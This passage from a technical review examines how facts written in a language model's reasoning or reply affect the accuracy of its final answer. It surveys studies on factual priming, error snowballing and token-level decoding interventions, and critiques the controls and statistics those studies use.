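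The effect of related facts is called factual priming. To isolate it, Gekhman and colleagues took lists of facts from the model's own reasoning and filtered them so they didn't give away the answer. They gave the model each list either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning, and both worked clearly better than filler. On EntityQuestions, using the list in place of the reasoning matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

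The filter kept facts that mention the correct answer in a different context. A stricter filter, which removed every mention of the answer, reduced the benefit, so part of the gain came from having the answer somewhere in the text. The remaining facts still helped clearly more than filler, which is the study's cleanest evidence for priming.

Even so, the remaining facts can help in more than one way. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the seventh king after filler but answered correctly after a list of the first nine. The list may have made the tenth name easier to recall, but it also showed that the seventh king wasn't the answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test true but unrelated facts, which could simply be taken from the reasoning for a different question. Such a test would show how much of the benefit depends on relevance.

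### Do false facts cause wrong answers?

Reasoning traces that contained a false fact led to a correct answer less often than traces without one, by 15 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified and 39 points on EntityQuestions. To control for question difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. For questions with at least 10 traces of each kind, they plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts do harm.

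A slope below 1 could also come from sampling noise. Accuracy estimated from a handful of traces is imprecise, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens an ordinary regression line. If false facts had no effect, the expected slope would be

$$\frac{V}{V + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true accuracies $p$ across questions, and $n$ is the number of traces without false facts. If the accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $n$ is 10, the slope is 0.83 with no effect at all. With 50 traces it is 0.96. Most questions may have had many more than 10 traces, so this doesn't explain the result away, but the average difference within questions would be better evidence than the slope.

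The last two rows of the table cover the same questions, so they give a rough estimate of that difference. Keeping only traces whose facts were all true raised accuracy by 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. Even if only a quarter of the fact-stating traces contained an error, the average gap within questions would be about 4 to 6 points. Most of the original gaps of 15 and 39 points therefore seem to reflect harder questions.

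The labels could also be wrong more often for harder facts. The verifier, Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search, had instructions to label a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have rejected obscure facts that were true. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but 20 is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

Even among answers to the same question, the link between false facts and wrong answers may not be causal. A model might choose the wrong architect early in its reasoning and then write false facts that fit that choice. The early choice would then cause both the false facts and the wrong answer. To test for this, researchers could insert a false fact into reasoning that had none, regenerate the answer, and compare it with the answer regenerated after inserting a true fact. Gekhman and colleagues didn't run this test.

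Choosing traces with true facts can improve accuracy even if the facts don't cause the correct answer. True facts only need to be more common in traces that answer correctly. But the gains in the table require sampling many traces and checking every fact with a search engine, which a user could instead use to look up the answer directly.

### Recalling a fact and working it out

Facts in a model's reasoning can help it recall an answer it already stores, or they can serve as steps for working the answer out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to separate the two with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model stores a fact, the study gives it the original passage up to the missing name or date. Without reasoning, the model must correctly complete the passage, or answer a question added at the end, in more than half of eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, it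 must also correctly answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, two questions ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and two ask which band played its first show at that club.

The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they hadn't known directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they didn't seem to store. If they mostly derived answers from other knowledge, they should have recovered more of the facts they didn't store. The study acknowledges that this isn't decisive, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the facts needed to derive it.

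The definitions widen the gap between storing and knowing. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would count as storing 99% of facts and knowing only 66%. The gap is smaller when each question direction is measured separately. GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the facts it stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

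Some facts, especially those near the threshold, will also newly count as known on a second test by chance. Repeating the test without reasoning would show how many. The study found that reasoning made correct answers more consistent, so the gain isn't simply due to more varied guesses.

The storage test is an example of how other facts contribute. Its passage, with a median length of about 100 words, omits the answer but supplies the surrounding facts in the order in which the model probably saw them during training. If a model can complete a fact there but can't recall it from a bare question, it depends on that context. Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for facts from these pages, compared with 11.3 for popular facts.

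Reasoning prompts seem to affect multi-step inference differently from factual recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step to models that already reason by default. The instruction raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but accuracy on the MATH dataset fell in three models. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more with questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than with simple ones, though they had few of the labelled questions, so the comparison was imprecise.

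The opera house question needs two steps, so a researcher should also test the model on each step separately. If the model correctly answers who designed the building and where Utzon was born, but fails the combined question, writing "Utzon" helps it connect two facts it can already recall. If it gives Utzon's birthplace only after writing other facts about him, those facts prime its recall of the birthplace.

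An insertion experiment suggests that linking facts can bring large gains. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short linking facts, such as "Sydney Opera House, architect, Jørn Utzon". A second, unchanged model answered with or without these facts. Both versions also included a small set of retrieved facts that didn't contain the answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the inserted facts raised average accuracy on three multi-step datasets from 24.4% to 31.3%. On three single-step datasets, average accuracy rose only from 32.8% to 34.5%. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were 6.8 points on the multi-step datasets and 3.8 points on the single-step ones. The training questions were all multi-step, which may explain some of the difference. But accuracy also rose by about 18 to 20 points on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions that the training didn't include.

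Because only the inserted facts changed, they caused the gains. But Ying and colleagues rewarded the first model whenever the second one answered correctly, so the first model could be rewarded for working out the answer itself and putting it in the inserted text. Removing every inserted fact that contains the answer, as Gekhman and colleagues' stricter filter does, would show how much of the gain comes from the linking facts.

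### Why the truth of earlier facts can matter

A false statement could affect a later answer even if the two are unrelated. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model trained on such text predicts it better if it tracks whether the preceding statements were true.

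They show how this could work in a small transformer with a single attention layer. Each training example has a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, like "Churchill's nationality, British, capital of France, Paris". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute $g(x')$ a probability of

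$$p(g(x') \mid x, y, x') = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible attributes. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and there are 512 attributes, this is about 0.80 every time. A model that checks the first pair can give $g(x')$ a probability close to 1 after a correct pair and close to 1/512 after a wrong one.

In a simplified version of the model, attention adds a vector for the first pair to the hidden state that predicts $y'$. If opposing terms have equal weights, this vector is

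$$a\,\big(e_{s(y)} - e_x\big) + b\,\big(u_{g(x)} - u_y\big)$$

Here $e$ is a subject's input vector, $u$ is the output direction of an attribute, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and $s(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. If $y$ is correct, the terms in each bracket cancel and the vector is zero, whereas nothing cancels if $y$ is wrong. With unequal weights, a correct pair still gives a shorter vector than a wrong one. The model then rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length. When the first pair is correct, it takes up less of that length, so the support for $g(x')$ takes up more and the model becomes more confident in $g(x')$.

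In a version where all the parameters were trained, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but its hidden states began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500. By then it had also learned to lower its confidence in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong. This happened even though only 1% of the training examples were false.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But in such labels, a false event is usually one the article reports as not having happened. An article can report that truthfully, so this result is little evidence that false claims cluster.

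Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower when the test sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. This insertion test, which the reasoning-trace study lacks, shows that false context can cause errors. They also added a vector pointing from the average hidden state for false sentences towards the average for true ones. This generally raised the probability of the correct language.

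The false sentences were also about languages, so the model may have learned that this text pairs people with the wrong language. False statements about chemistry or geography would test whether falsehood alone causes the effect. Comparing false sentences with true ones also combines the harm from the false ones with any benefit from the true ones, as in the invented example.

Context also changes how a model represents the truth of a statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters support or refute the same statement. They subtracted the hidden state for the false reply from the one for the true reply, and compared the resulting vectors with and without context. The angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers and shrank in the middle layers. After that, it stayed about the same or grew again,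 depending on the dataset.

Context usually made the vector longer as well, which means it separated true and false replies more clearly. In Llama 3.1 8B's final layer, the squared length rose by 34% on average when the context agreed with what models tend to have learned, and by 20% when the context contradicted it. In Llama and Mistral, relevant context usually turned the vector further than random text did, though not on legal documents. In the two smaller models, relevant context differed from random text mainly in its effect on the vector's length.

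These changes in the hidden state didn't consistently match changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", and Adarsh and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. A fact can therefore change the hidden state noticeably without changing the answer, so measuring changes in the hidden state can't replace editing the text and grading the result.

### Snowballing and drift

Earlier studies had suggested that one error leads to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly and then explained with at least one false claim. When the models judged their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to justify the answer they had given, not just because they lacked knowledge.

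Here the wrong answer comes first and seems to produce the false facts, whereas in factual priming the facts come first and can affect the answer. If the opera house reply began with "Toronto" and then credited Gehry with the building, correcting "Gehry" would not change the stated answer. The 67% and 87% are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the models rejected true claims, since a model that rejected every claim would identify all of its mistakes.

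Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, found a similar pattern in longer text. Language models writing Wikipedia-style biographies tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later. Stopping earlier made the biographies more accurate but less informative. Calling an external service to bring the model back to correct facts didn't help.

Earlier mistakes may cause this drift, but so may the order of the facts. Biographies usually start with well-known facts, such as a person's profession, and move on to details that models recall less reliably. Stopping early would raise accuracy under either explanation. To separate the two, a researcher could ask for one of the later details first. If the model still got it wrong, the detail was probably hard to recall. The researcher could also replace an early true fact with a false one and regenerate the rest to test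 whether errors spread.

Later results make it more likely that early errors cause some of the later ones. Ravfogel and colleagues inserted false sentences and found that they can lower the probability of a correct fact in a newer model. But differences within questions are small in Gekhman and colleagues' data, which suggests that question difficulty explains much of the link between early and late errors. The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

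### Claims that rest on other claims

When one fact depends on another, grading them separately can be misleading. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) grade claims together as a sequence $(y_1, \ldots, y_n)$, which passes only if every claim $y_i$ follows from the earlier claims, the question and a body of accepted knowledge.

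Under coherent factuality, the reply "It was designed by Frank Gehry, who was born in Copenhagen" fails because its first claim is false, even though the actual architect was born in Copenhagen. Deleting that claim doesn't fix the reply, because "who was born in Copenhagen" would no longer refer to anyone. The reply needs a true statement about the architect before it gives his birthplace.

To apply this automatically, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. They gave each claim a risk score based on how often it appeared in five other replies, then removed high-risk claims along with everything that depended on them. They used graded examples to choose the risk cut-off, so that the remaining text passes with at least a chosen probability. On the MATH dataset, 90% of the filtered solutions were coherent, and the filtering kept close to 80% of the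 claims.

They then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The table shows how often the completed solutions were wrong. Without filtering, the error rate was 28%.

| Target error rate for the filter | Claims filtered separately | Claims filtered with the claims they rest on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

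The surrounding claims therefore affected the final answer, and they helped more when the model also had the claims they depended on. The two filters remove different claims, so the remaining text may also differ in length or in how much of the solution it reveals. Filler can't control for this, but comparing solutions with equal numbers of remaining claims would help.

The method doesn't work for plain recall. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the results made no sense and contained loops, because the facts in a biography don't follow from one another. Utzon's year of birth, for example, doesn't follow from his profession. The model could still become more likely to recall the year after writing his profession, but coherent factuality doesn't measure this kind of influence, only logical support.

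### When a fact is decorative

A fact in the reply is decorative if it makes almost no difference to the answer. Changing it alone is not enough to establish this, because another fact may be sufficient. Zhao, Sun and colleagues address the problem in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) with two tests for each step $s$ of a model's reasoning. The necessity test changes the step while leaving the earlier steps $c$ intact. The sufficiency test first corrupts the earlier steps and then checks whether the step still matters. With $s'$ and $c'$ as the altered versions and $a$ as the model's original answer, the average of the two is

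$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(a \mid c,s) - p(a \mid c,s')\big| + \big|p(a \mid c',s) - p(a \mid c',s')\big|\Big)$$

In the earlier example of "a Dane named Jørn Utzon", accuracy was 80% with both words intact, 78% with one of them changed and 20% with both changed. For "Utzon", the necessity test gives a difference of 0.02 and the sufficiency test gives 0.58, which average to a score of 0.30. The necessity test alone would suggest that the name contributes almost nothing to accuracy.

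Zhao and colleagues applied the score to mathematics problems, adding small random amounts to the numbers in each step. For a Qwen-2.5 model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Steps in which the model checked its own work could also be decorative. About 12% of them scored below 0.005 in the Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model.

The score comes from making the model answer immediately after each step. Early in a solution, the model may be unable to answer with or without the step, so an early step can score close to zero even if everything later depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average, and it means the true share of decorative steps is probably lower than these scores suggest. Letting the model finish its reasoning would avoid the problem, but the model could then correct the altered number.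 None of these figures come from tests of recalled facts.

Replacing a fact with a false one also measures how much harm an error would do, which can differ from how much the true fact helps. Suppose a model names Copenhagen 98% of the time when the architect isn't mentioned, 98% of the time after "Utzon" and 60% of the time after "Gehry". Both versions of the necessity test are valid, but they measure different things. Replacing "Utzon" with "Gehry" makes the name look important because the rate falls by 38 percentage points, but removing the name leaves the rate unchanged, so the true name added nothing.

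A true fact can help most when the model stores the answer but doesn't reliably recall it from the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, this recall failure was most common for little-known subjects and for questions that reverse the order in which the training text probably gave the fact. If the model almost always answers correctly from the question alone, a true fact can hardly raise its accuracy, although a false one may still lower it. If the model doesn't store the answer, related facts help only when it can work out or guess the answer from them. For the opera house question, a researcher can find out which case applies by asking for the city with and without the architect's name before altering individual tokens.

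## Intervening only at factual tokens to raise accuracy

If writing "Utzon" makes a model more likely to name Copenhagen, a system that corrects the architect's name as the model writes could also correct the city. Such a system first detects a risky step, such as one where the next token would start a name. It then takes the token from another model, changes the scores of the candidate tokens, or adds a vector to the hidden state (steering), and the model continues from the result. If a few tokens decide whether an answer is correct, acting on those tokens alone should bring most of the benefit of acting on every token, and acting on an equal number of random tokens should bring very little.

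### Replacing the critical tokens

Jin and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2024, motivated by evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it recall facts less reliably than the pretrained model it came from. In their method, collaborative decoding, the instruction-tuned model samples each token, and a classifier labels the token as critical or not. If it is critical, the pretrained model's most probable token replaces it. In the opera house reply, the instruction-tuned model might sample "Frank" after "designed by", and the pretrained model might replace it with "Jørn". But if the instruction-tuned model sampled "an", as in "an American architect", the classifier would probably not label it critical, and the pretrained model could only replace a later token.

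The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA replies that contain an accepted answer.

| Who writes the tokens | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, sampling | 66.7 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, greedy | 69.7 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 77.4 |
| Pretrained model at high-entropy tokens | 71.1 | 76.5 | 85.5 | 79.0 |
| Pretrained model at critical tokens | 72.4 | 79.9 | 88.0 | 80.1 |
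| Pretrained model at all tokens | 76.8 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 76.6 |

In the Llama models, replacing only the critical tokens, a minority of the total, gave 57% to 64% of the gain from using the pretrained model throughout. In Mistral, replacing only the critical tokens helped more than using the pretrained model throughout, perhaps because Jin and colleagues had designed the pretrained model's prompt for Llama.

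The experiments did not include a control that replaced random tokens. The closest control replaced the tokens with the highest entropy, about 10% of the total, and scored 1.0 to 3.4 points lower than replacing the critical tokens. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, although the classifier may also have selected more tokens than the control did.

Combining models of different sizes had a larger effect. When the 7B model wrote the ordinary tokens and the pretrained 70B model wrote the critical ones, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 80.4%. But the critical tokens include the answer, so the larger model often wrote the name that the grader checked for. One would have to replace every critical token except the answer to find out whether earlier facts such as "Utzon" also helped.

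On biographies, collaborative decoding scored about the same as greedy decoding, with FActScores of 63.9 and 63.8 for the 7B model. Both scored higher than sampling (58.0) but gave biographical information for fewer of the names (about 38%, against 42%). Collaborative decoding depends on the pretrained model recalling facts better than the instruction-tuned one, and Jin and colleagues warn that newer training methods may remove that advantage.

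### Steering at every step

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses probes to find directions in the hidden states that separate true answers from false ones. It then pushes the hidden states in those directions at every step of the reply. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) cites a gain of 32.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model.

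That gain didn't carry over to trivia. Jin and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with the intervention built in answered 48.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary model. Steering every step can therefore lower accuracy a lot. Steering fewer tokens might have avoided some of the loss, but the direction itself may have been the problem, because it came from TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions.

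### Penalising risky candidates

Ryu and colleagues use a single model and measure how much a token's log-probability drops without certain MLPs. They had found that this drop is large for answers, entities and numbers. They calculate it for each candidate token before the model picks one. In wrong TruthfulQA replies, very large drops were more common among false tokens than among other tokens. Errors may not explain all of this difference, because the false passages probably contain more names and numbers than the rest of the reply.

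Running the model with and without those MLPs at every step is slow, so Ryu and colleagues train a small network to predict the signal from the hidden state and the candidate token. They add its prediction $\hat\delta(v)$ to a beam search, which keeps the five best partial replies at each step and considers twelve next tokens for each. A candidate $v$ gets the score

$$S(v) = \log p(v) - 0.5\,\max(0,\hat\delta(v)-3) + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[0.5 \le \hat\delta(v) < 3]$$

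The last term is a bonus of 0.3 for a signal between 0.5 and 3. Suppose "Frank" has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5, while "Jørn" has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2. "Frank" scores −0.69 − 1 = −1.69 and "Jørn" scores −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90, so "Jørn" moves ahead.

The table compares greedy decoding, ordinary beam search and the full method, in that order.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
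|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful (%) | 62.9 / 63.6 / 62.0 | 66.3 / 66.9 / 67.6 | 65.0 / 65.5 / 66.4 |
| TruthfulQA, informative (%) | 69.9 / 71.3 / 78.2 | 62.3 / 63.2 / 65.3 | 60.9 / 62.7 / 62.8 |
| FActScore, biographies | 47.1 / 44.9 / 67.2 | 47.0 / 48.2 / 47.9 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 40.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (%) | 35.7 / 53.6 / 39.8 | 35.2 / 41.2 / 41.2 | 48.1 / 48.4 / 49.6 |

The 20-point gain on Llama's biographies didn't appear in the other two models. On TruthfulQA, Llama's replies became more informative and slightly less truthful. On TriviaQA, the method was at most 1.2 points better than ordinary beam search, and with Llama it was much worse.

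Ryu and colleagues attribute the low exact-match scores partly to longer replies. On Natural Questions, Llama's replies grew from 12 tokens with greedy decoding to 44. The researchers therefore also count a reply as correct if it contains the accepted answer anywhere. Those results seem to have the two datasets swapped, because one rival method gets 59.8% on TriviaQA by exact match but only 42.4% by the looser rule, which should accept every exact match. If so, their method left Llama's TriviaQA score almost unchanged and raised its Natural Questions score from 41.9% to 49.6%, although longer replies also have more chances to contain the accepted answer.

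The method scores every candidate at every step and is selective only through its thresholds. The ablations remove the penalty or the bonus, using 100 questions per dataset. None of them compares the selected tokens with random ones or tests a penalty that applies equally everywhere. On TruthfulQA, the version without the penalty or the bonus scored 43.6%, while the full method scored 52.8% in one run and 48.2% in another with the same settings. With that much variation between runs, the separate contributions of the penalty and the bonus are uncertain.

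Another comparison raises doubts about the signal. The small network's predictions fell in the same range as the real signal (below 0.5, between 0.5 and 3, or above 3) for only 56% to 69% of candidates. Yet using these predictions gave slightly better TruthfulQA results than using the real signal in all three models. Shuffling the predictions among the candidates at each step would show whether it matters which tokens get the penalty.

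The interventions also make some correct answers wrong. On HotpotQA, ordinary beam search answered 34.7% of questions correctly and the full method answered 35.7%, but the method kept only 84.6% of the answers that beam search got right. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 questions in which the method corrected 19 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong.

### Contrasting the model with a weakened copy

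*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also selects tokens by type, but these are tokens the model attends to rather than steps at which it generates text. The method blocks attention to punctuation in the first five layers and, separately, to content words such as "architect" and "Opera" in the middle layers. Both changes make the model less accurate. When asked for the most popular sport in Japan, the normal model answered baseball and the weakened one answered sumo.

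LayerCake then favours tokens that lose probability when the model is weakened:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(v) = (1+\alpha)\log p(v) - \log p_{\text{weakened}}(v) + \text{constant}$$

It does this for each kind of blocking and averages the two results. Suppose the model gives "Copen" and "Aar" a probability of 0.4 each, and blocking the content words lowers "Copen" to 0.1 but leaves "Aar" at 0.4. The formula then makes "Copen" four times as probable as "Aar", whatever the value of $\alpha$.

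Intervening only at factual tokens raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1% on TriviaQA and from 18.2% to 21.6% on Natural Questions. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, it raised the score from 34.2% to 37.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 34.7% to 40.1% for Llama 3 8B. Wu and colleagues compared threshold settings on TruthfulQA, so the gains there may be somewhat too high.

The ablation blocks one kind of token at a time. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly with each kind blocked. Without blocking, the model answered 34.2% correctly.

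| Layers with blocked attention | Content words | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 5–16 | 37.7 | 32.3 |
| 17–27 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
| 28–31 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| All | 33.7 | 29.8 |

The choice of layers matters, since blocking the same tokens in every layer lowered accuracy. But the ablation doesn't include random tokens or all tokens, so it can't show that content words provide a better contrast than other words. The punctuation group includes the marker at the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention and may account for much of that group's effect.

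LayerCake changes the scores at every generation step, so its results don't show whether changing them only at "in", just before the city, would be enough. In the one comparison that concerns the other facts in a reply, blocking content words only in the question gave 19.4% accuracy on Natural Questions, and blocking them in the reply too raised it to 19.9%. Most of the benefit came from the question's words, although replies in this dataset may contain few other facts. The multiple-choice tests can't measure informativeness, because the model only ranks prewritten answers.

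### Truthful answers that contain less

Sun's June 2026 study gives the strongest evidence against these methods, covering 15 of them and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Sun trains the learned methods on separate data, uses more than one judge, and compares the results with those of simple changes such as a different temperature.

Sun looked more closely at TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts the scores of candidate tokens. It seemed to gain 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with TruthfulQA. Trained on other data and tested on all 817 questions with Llama 3 8B, it scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +1.1. Sun attributes the original gain to the overlap, but the score fell by 1.5 points in another experiment with 27% overlap, so the cause is unclear. The choice of judge had an even larger effect. On a smaller sample,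 TRACE-LD scored 1 point above greedy decoding with one judge and 21 points below with another.

TRACE-LD changed 15.3% of 2,946 tokens. The changed tokens were spread evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the replies, and 53% were function words and 45% were content words. Sun describes these changes as diffuse and untargeted. TRACE-LD has a gate that could switch it off at safe steps, but the gate stayed almost fully open, with an average value of 0.997. Because TRACE-LD didn't learn to target factual tokens, its failure doesn't show that a method that did target them would also fail.

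Sun also tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores from the main model's. The table shows the results as the subtraction became stronger.

| Strength | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 42% | 40% |

TruthfulQA counts a reply such as "I don't know" as truthful but not informative. Truthfulness rose by 9 points while the share of useful answers fell by 26 points, and Sun concludes that the model became more cautious without becoming more factual. Reporting only truthfulness would have made this result look like an improvement.

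The weakest setting, which scored 66%, deserves more attention than Sun gives it. In the main comparison, greedy decoding scored 59%, and contrastive decoding, included only at a strength of 0.5, scored 57%. Sun doesn't explain the difference. If all these figures come from the same questions and judge, a small amount of contrast helped.

Asking the model to reason before answering raised accuracy more than most changes to token scores did. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA and from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.0 points on TriviaQA but almost nothing on TruthfulQA. Longer replies can't explain the gain, because a short form of reasoning gave Llama 75.0% on TruthfulQA with replies less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. This approach lets the model choose what to write before the answer and doesn't target any token. It is simpler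 than selecting reasoning traces that contain only true facts, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

### Steering at random positions

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) supply the random control that the other studies lack, but for tasks that don't concern facts. They add a fixed vector to the hidden state at each position with probability $p$, to make text less toxic or to make it express fear or sadness. They list reducing hallucination among the uses they haven't tested.

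In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the positions gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of positions gave over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition, two signs of poor text, rose with the share of positions steered. If a method steers a chosen half of the tokens and keeps 95% of the effect, ​its choice of tokens may therefore have contributed nothing.

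The result could differ for factual questions. If steering matters at only one step, such as the choice of architect, random steering reaches that step with probability $p$ and gives on average a share $p$ of the full gain. With $p = 0.5$, that would be 50% instead of 95%. If $m$ separate steps all need steering, the share falls to $p^m$, or 12.5% for three steps. A random control on factual questions could therefore both check a selection method and indicate, by the share of the gain that remains, how concentrated the effect is. That share could be higher than these estimates, because steering an earlier position can also help indirectly when later tokens attend to its altered hidden state.

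### Disturbing the choice of factual tokens

If factual tokens matter most, interfering with them should be especially harmful. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with watermarking, which changes how a model picks tokens so that software can later recognise the text as generated. All six watermarking methods tested made the model less accurate on questions whose answers appear in a supplied document, and the more detectable watermarks generally caused more errors. The paper breaks down the results by type of fact for one method, KGW, and there accuracy fell most on numbers and dates.

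A watermark can cause an error in two ways. It can change the scores at a factual decision point, which is a step where the model has to pick a token that matches the evidence. It can also change earlier words, which then affect the scores at that step. With $\tilde z_t$ for a token's score under the watermark, $z_t$ for its ordinary score, $y^0$ for the original text and $\tilde y$ for the watermarked text, the total change is

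$$\tilde z_t(v) - z_t(v \mid y^0_{<t}) = b_t(v) + \big[z_t(v \mid \tilde y_{<t}) - z_t(v \mid y^0_{<t})\big]$$

where $b_t(v)$ is the watermark's direct effect at step $t$. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the document gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark first leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", which makes the correct date less likely. It then changes the scores again at the date, and the model writes "May 21".

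To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues switched the watermark off whenever the next token was factual. The model's attention to the evidence still fell as the watermark on the other words became more detectable. It also fell when they asked the same question later in a series, but the order mattered much less without a watermark. Words with no factual content can therefore affect how a model reaches a fact, although less attention to the evidence doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

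Their remedy exempts from the watermark any token that belongs to a fact in the document, and strengthens attention to the evidence. Together, these changes removed about 90% of the accuracy loss, and software could still detect the watermark in 90% of texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. If accuracy were 90% without a watermark and 80% with one, removing 90% of the loss would raise it to 89%. Total errors would then fall from 20% to 11%, a reduction of 45%.

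Keeping the watermark equally detectable is a good control, because weakening it would also reduce errors. However, if the watermark adds a bonus to some tokens, the exemption may still let a wrong date that isn't in the document receive the bonus while the right one can't. More importantly, these models only had to copy facts from a document. The results show that protecting factual tokens can preserve an answer that the model would otherwise get right. Protection alone can't supply Utzon's birthplace to a model that doesn't recall it. Akarlar's patches also corrupted answers more often than they corrected them, though largely because the model was often wrong anyway.

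### Where to detect and where to act

Orgad and colleagues' probe detects errors best at the last token of the answer, when the model has already written "Toronto". The best place to intervene may be earlier, at "designed by", where the model chooses the architect, even if a probe there predicts the outcome much less accurately. A system could check the finished answer and, if the probe finds an error, return to "designed by" and generate a new continuation.

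Intervening at a risky step may also fail to improve accuracy. If the model has learned neither who the architect was nor where he was born, a detector may correctly estimate a 95% chance of error at every step, but an intervention that relies on what the model has learned is unlikely to help. At another step the chance of error may be only 40%, but choosing the right architect may remove most of it. The system should intervene where the expected gain in correct answers is largest, after subtracting the correct answers it would spoil.

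Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this difference in agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps. They took 1,864 attempts at tasks such as shopping in a simulated store. At every step except the last, they inserted advice from each of four sources, such as a critic or a stronger model, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 outcomes.

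They then ranked 14 measures of uncertainty twice, by how well they detected failed attempts and by how well they located the steps where advice helped. The two rankings were unrelated for one agent (correlation −0.12) and opposed for the other (−0.41). The model's own estimate that it was right was the measure most consistently aligned with the steps where advice helped. But it was among the weakest at detecting failure for one agent, and for the other it tended to be higher on failed attempts. When the advice drew on a record of past failures, even this measure had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the gains from advice across the steps of an attempt.

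The best step also depended on the kind of advice. The four sources of advice agreed moderately on which attempts could be saved, but hardly at all on where to intervene. Advice at random steps lowered the scores of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, by as much as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

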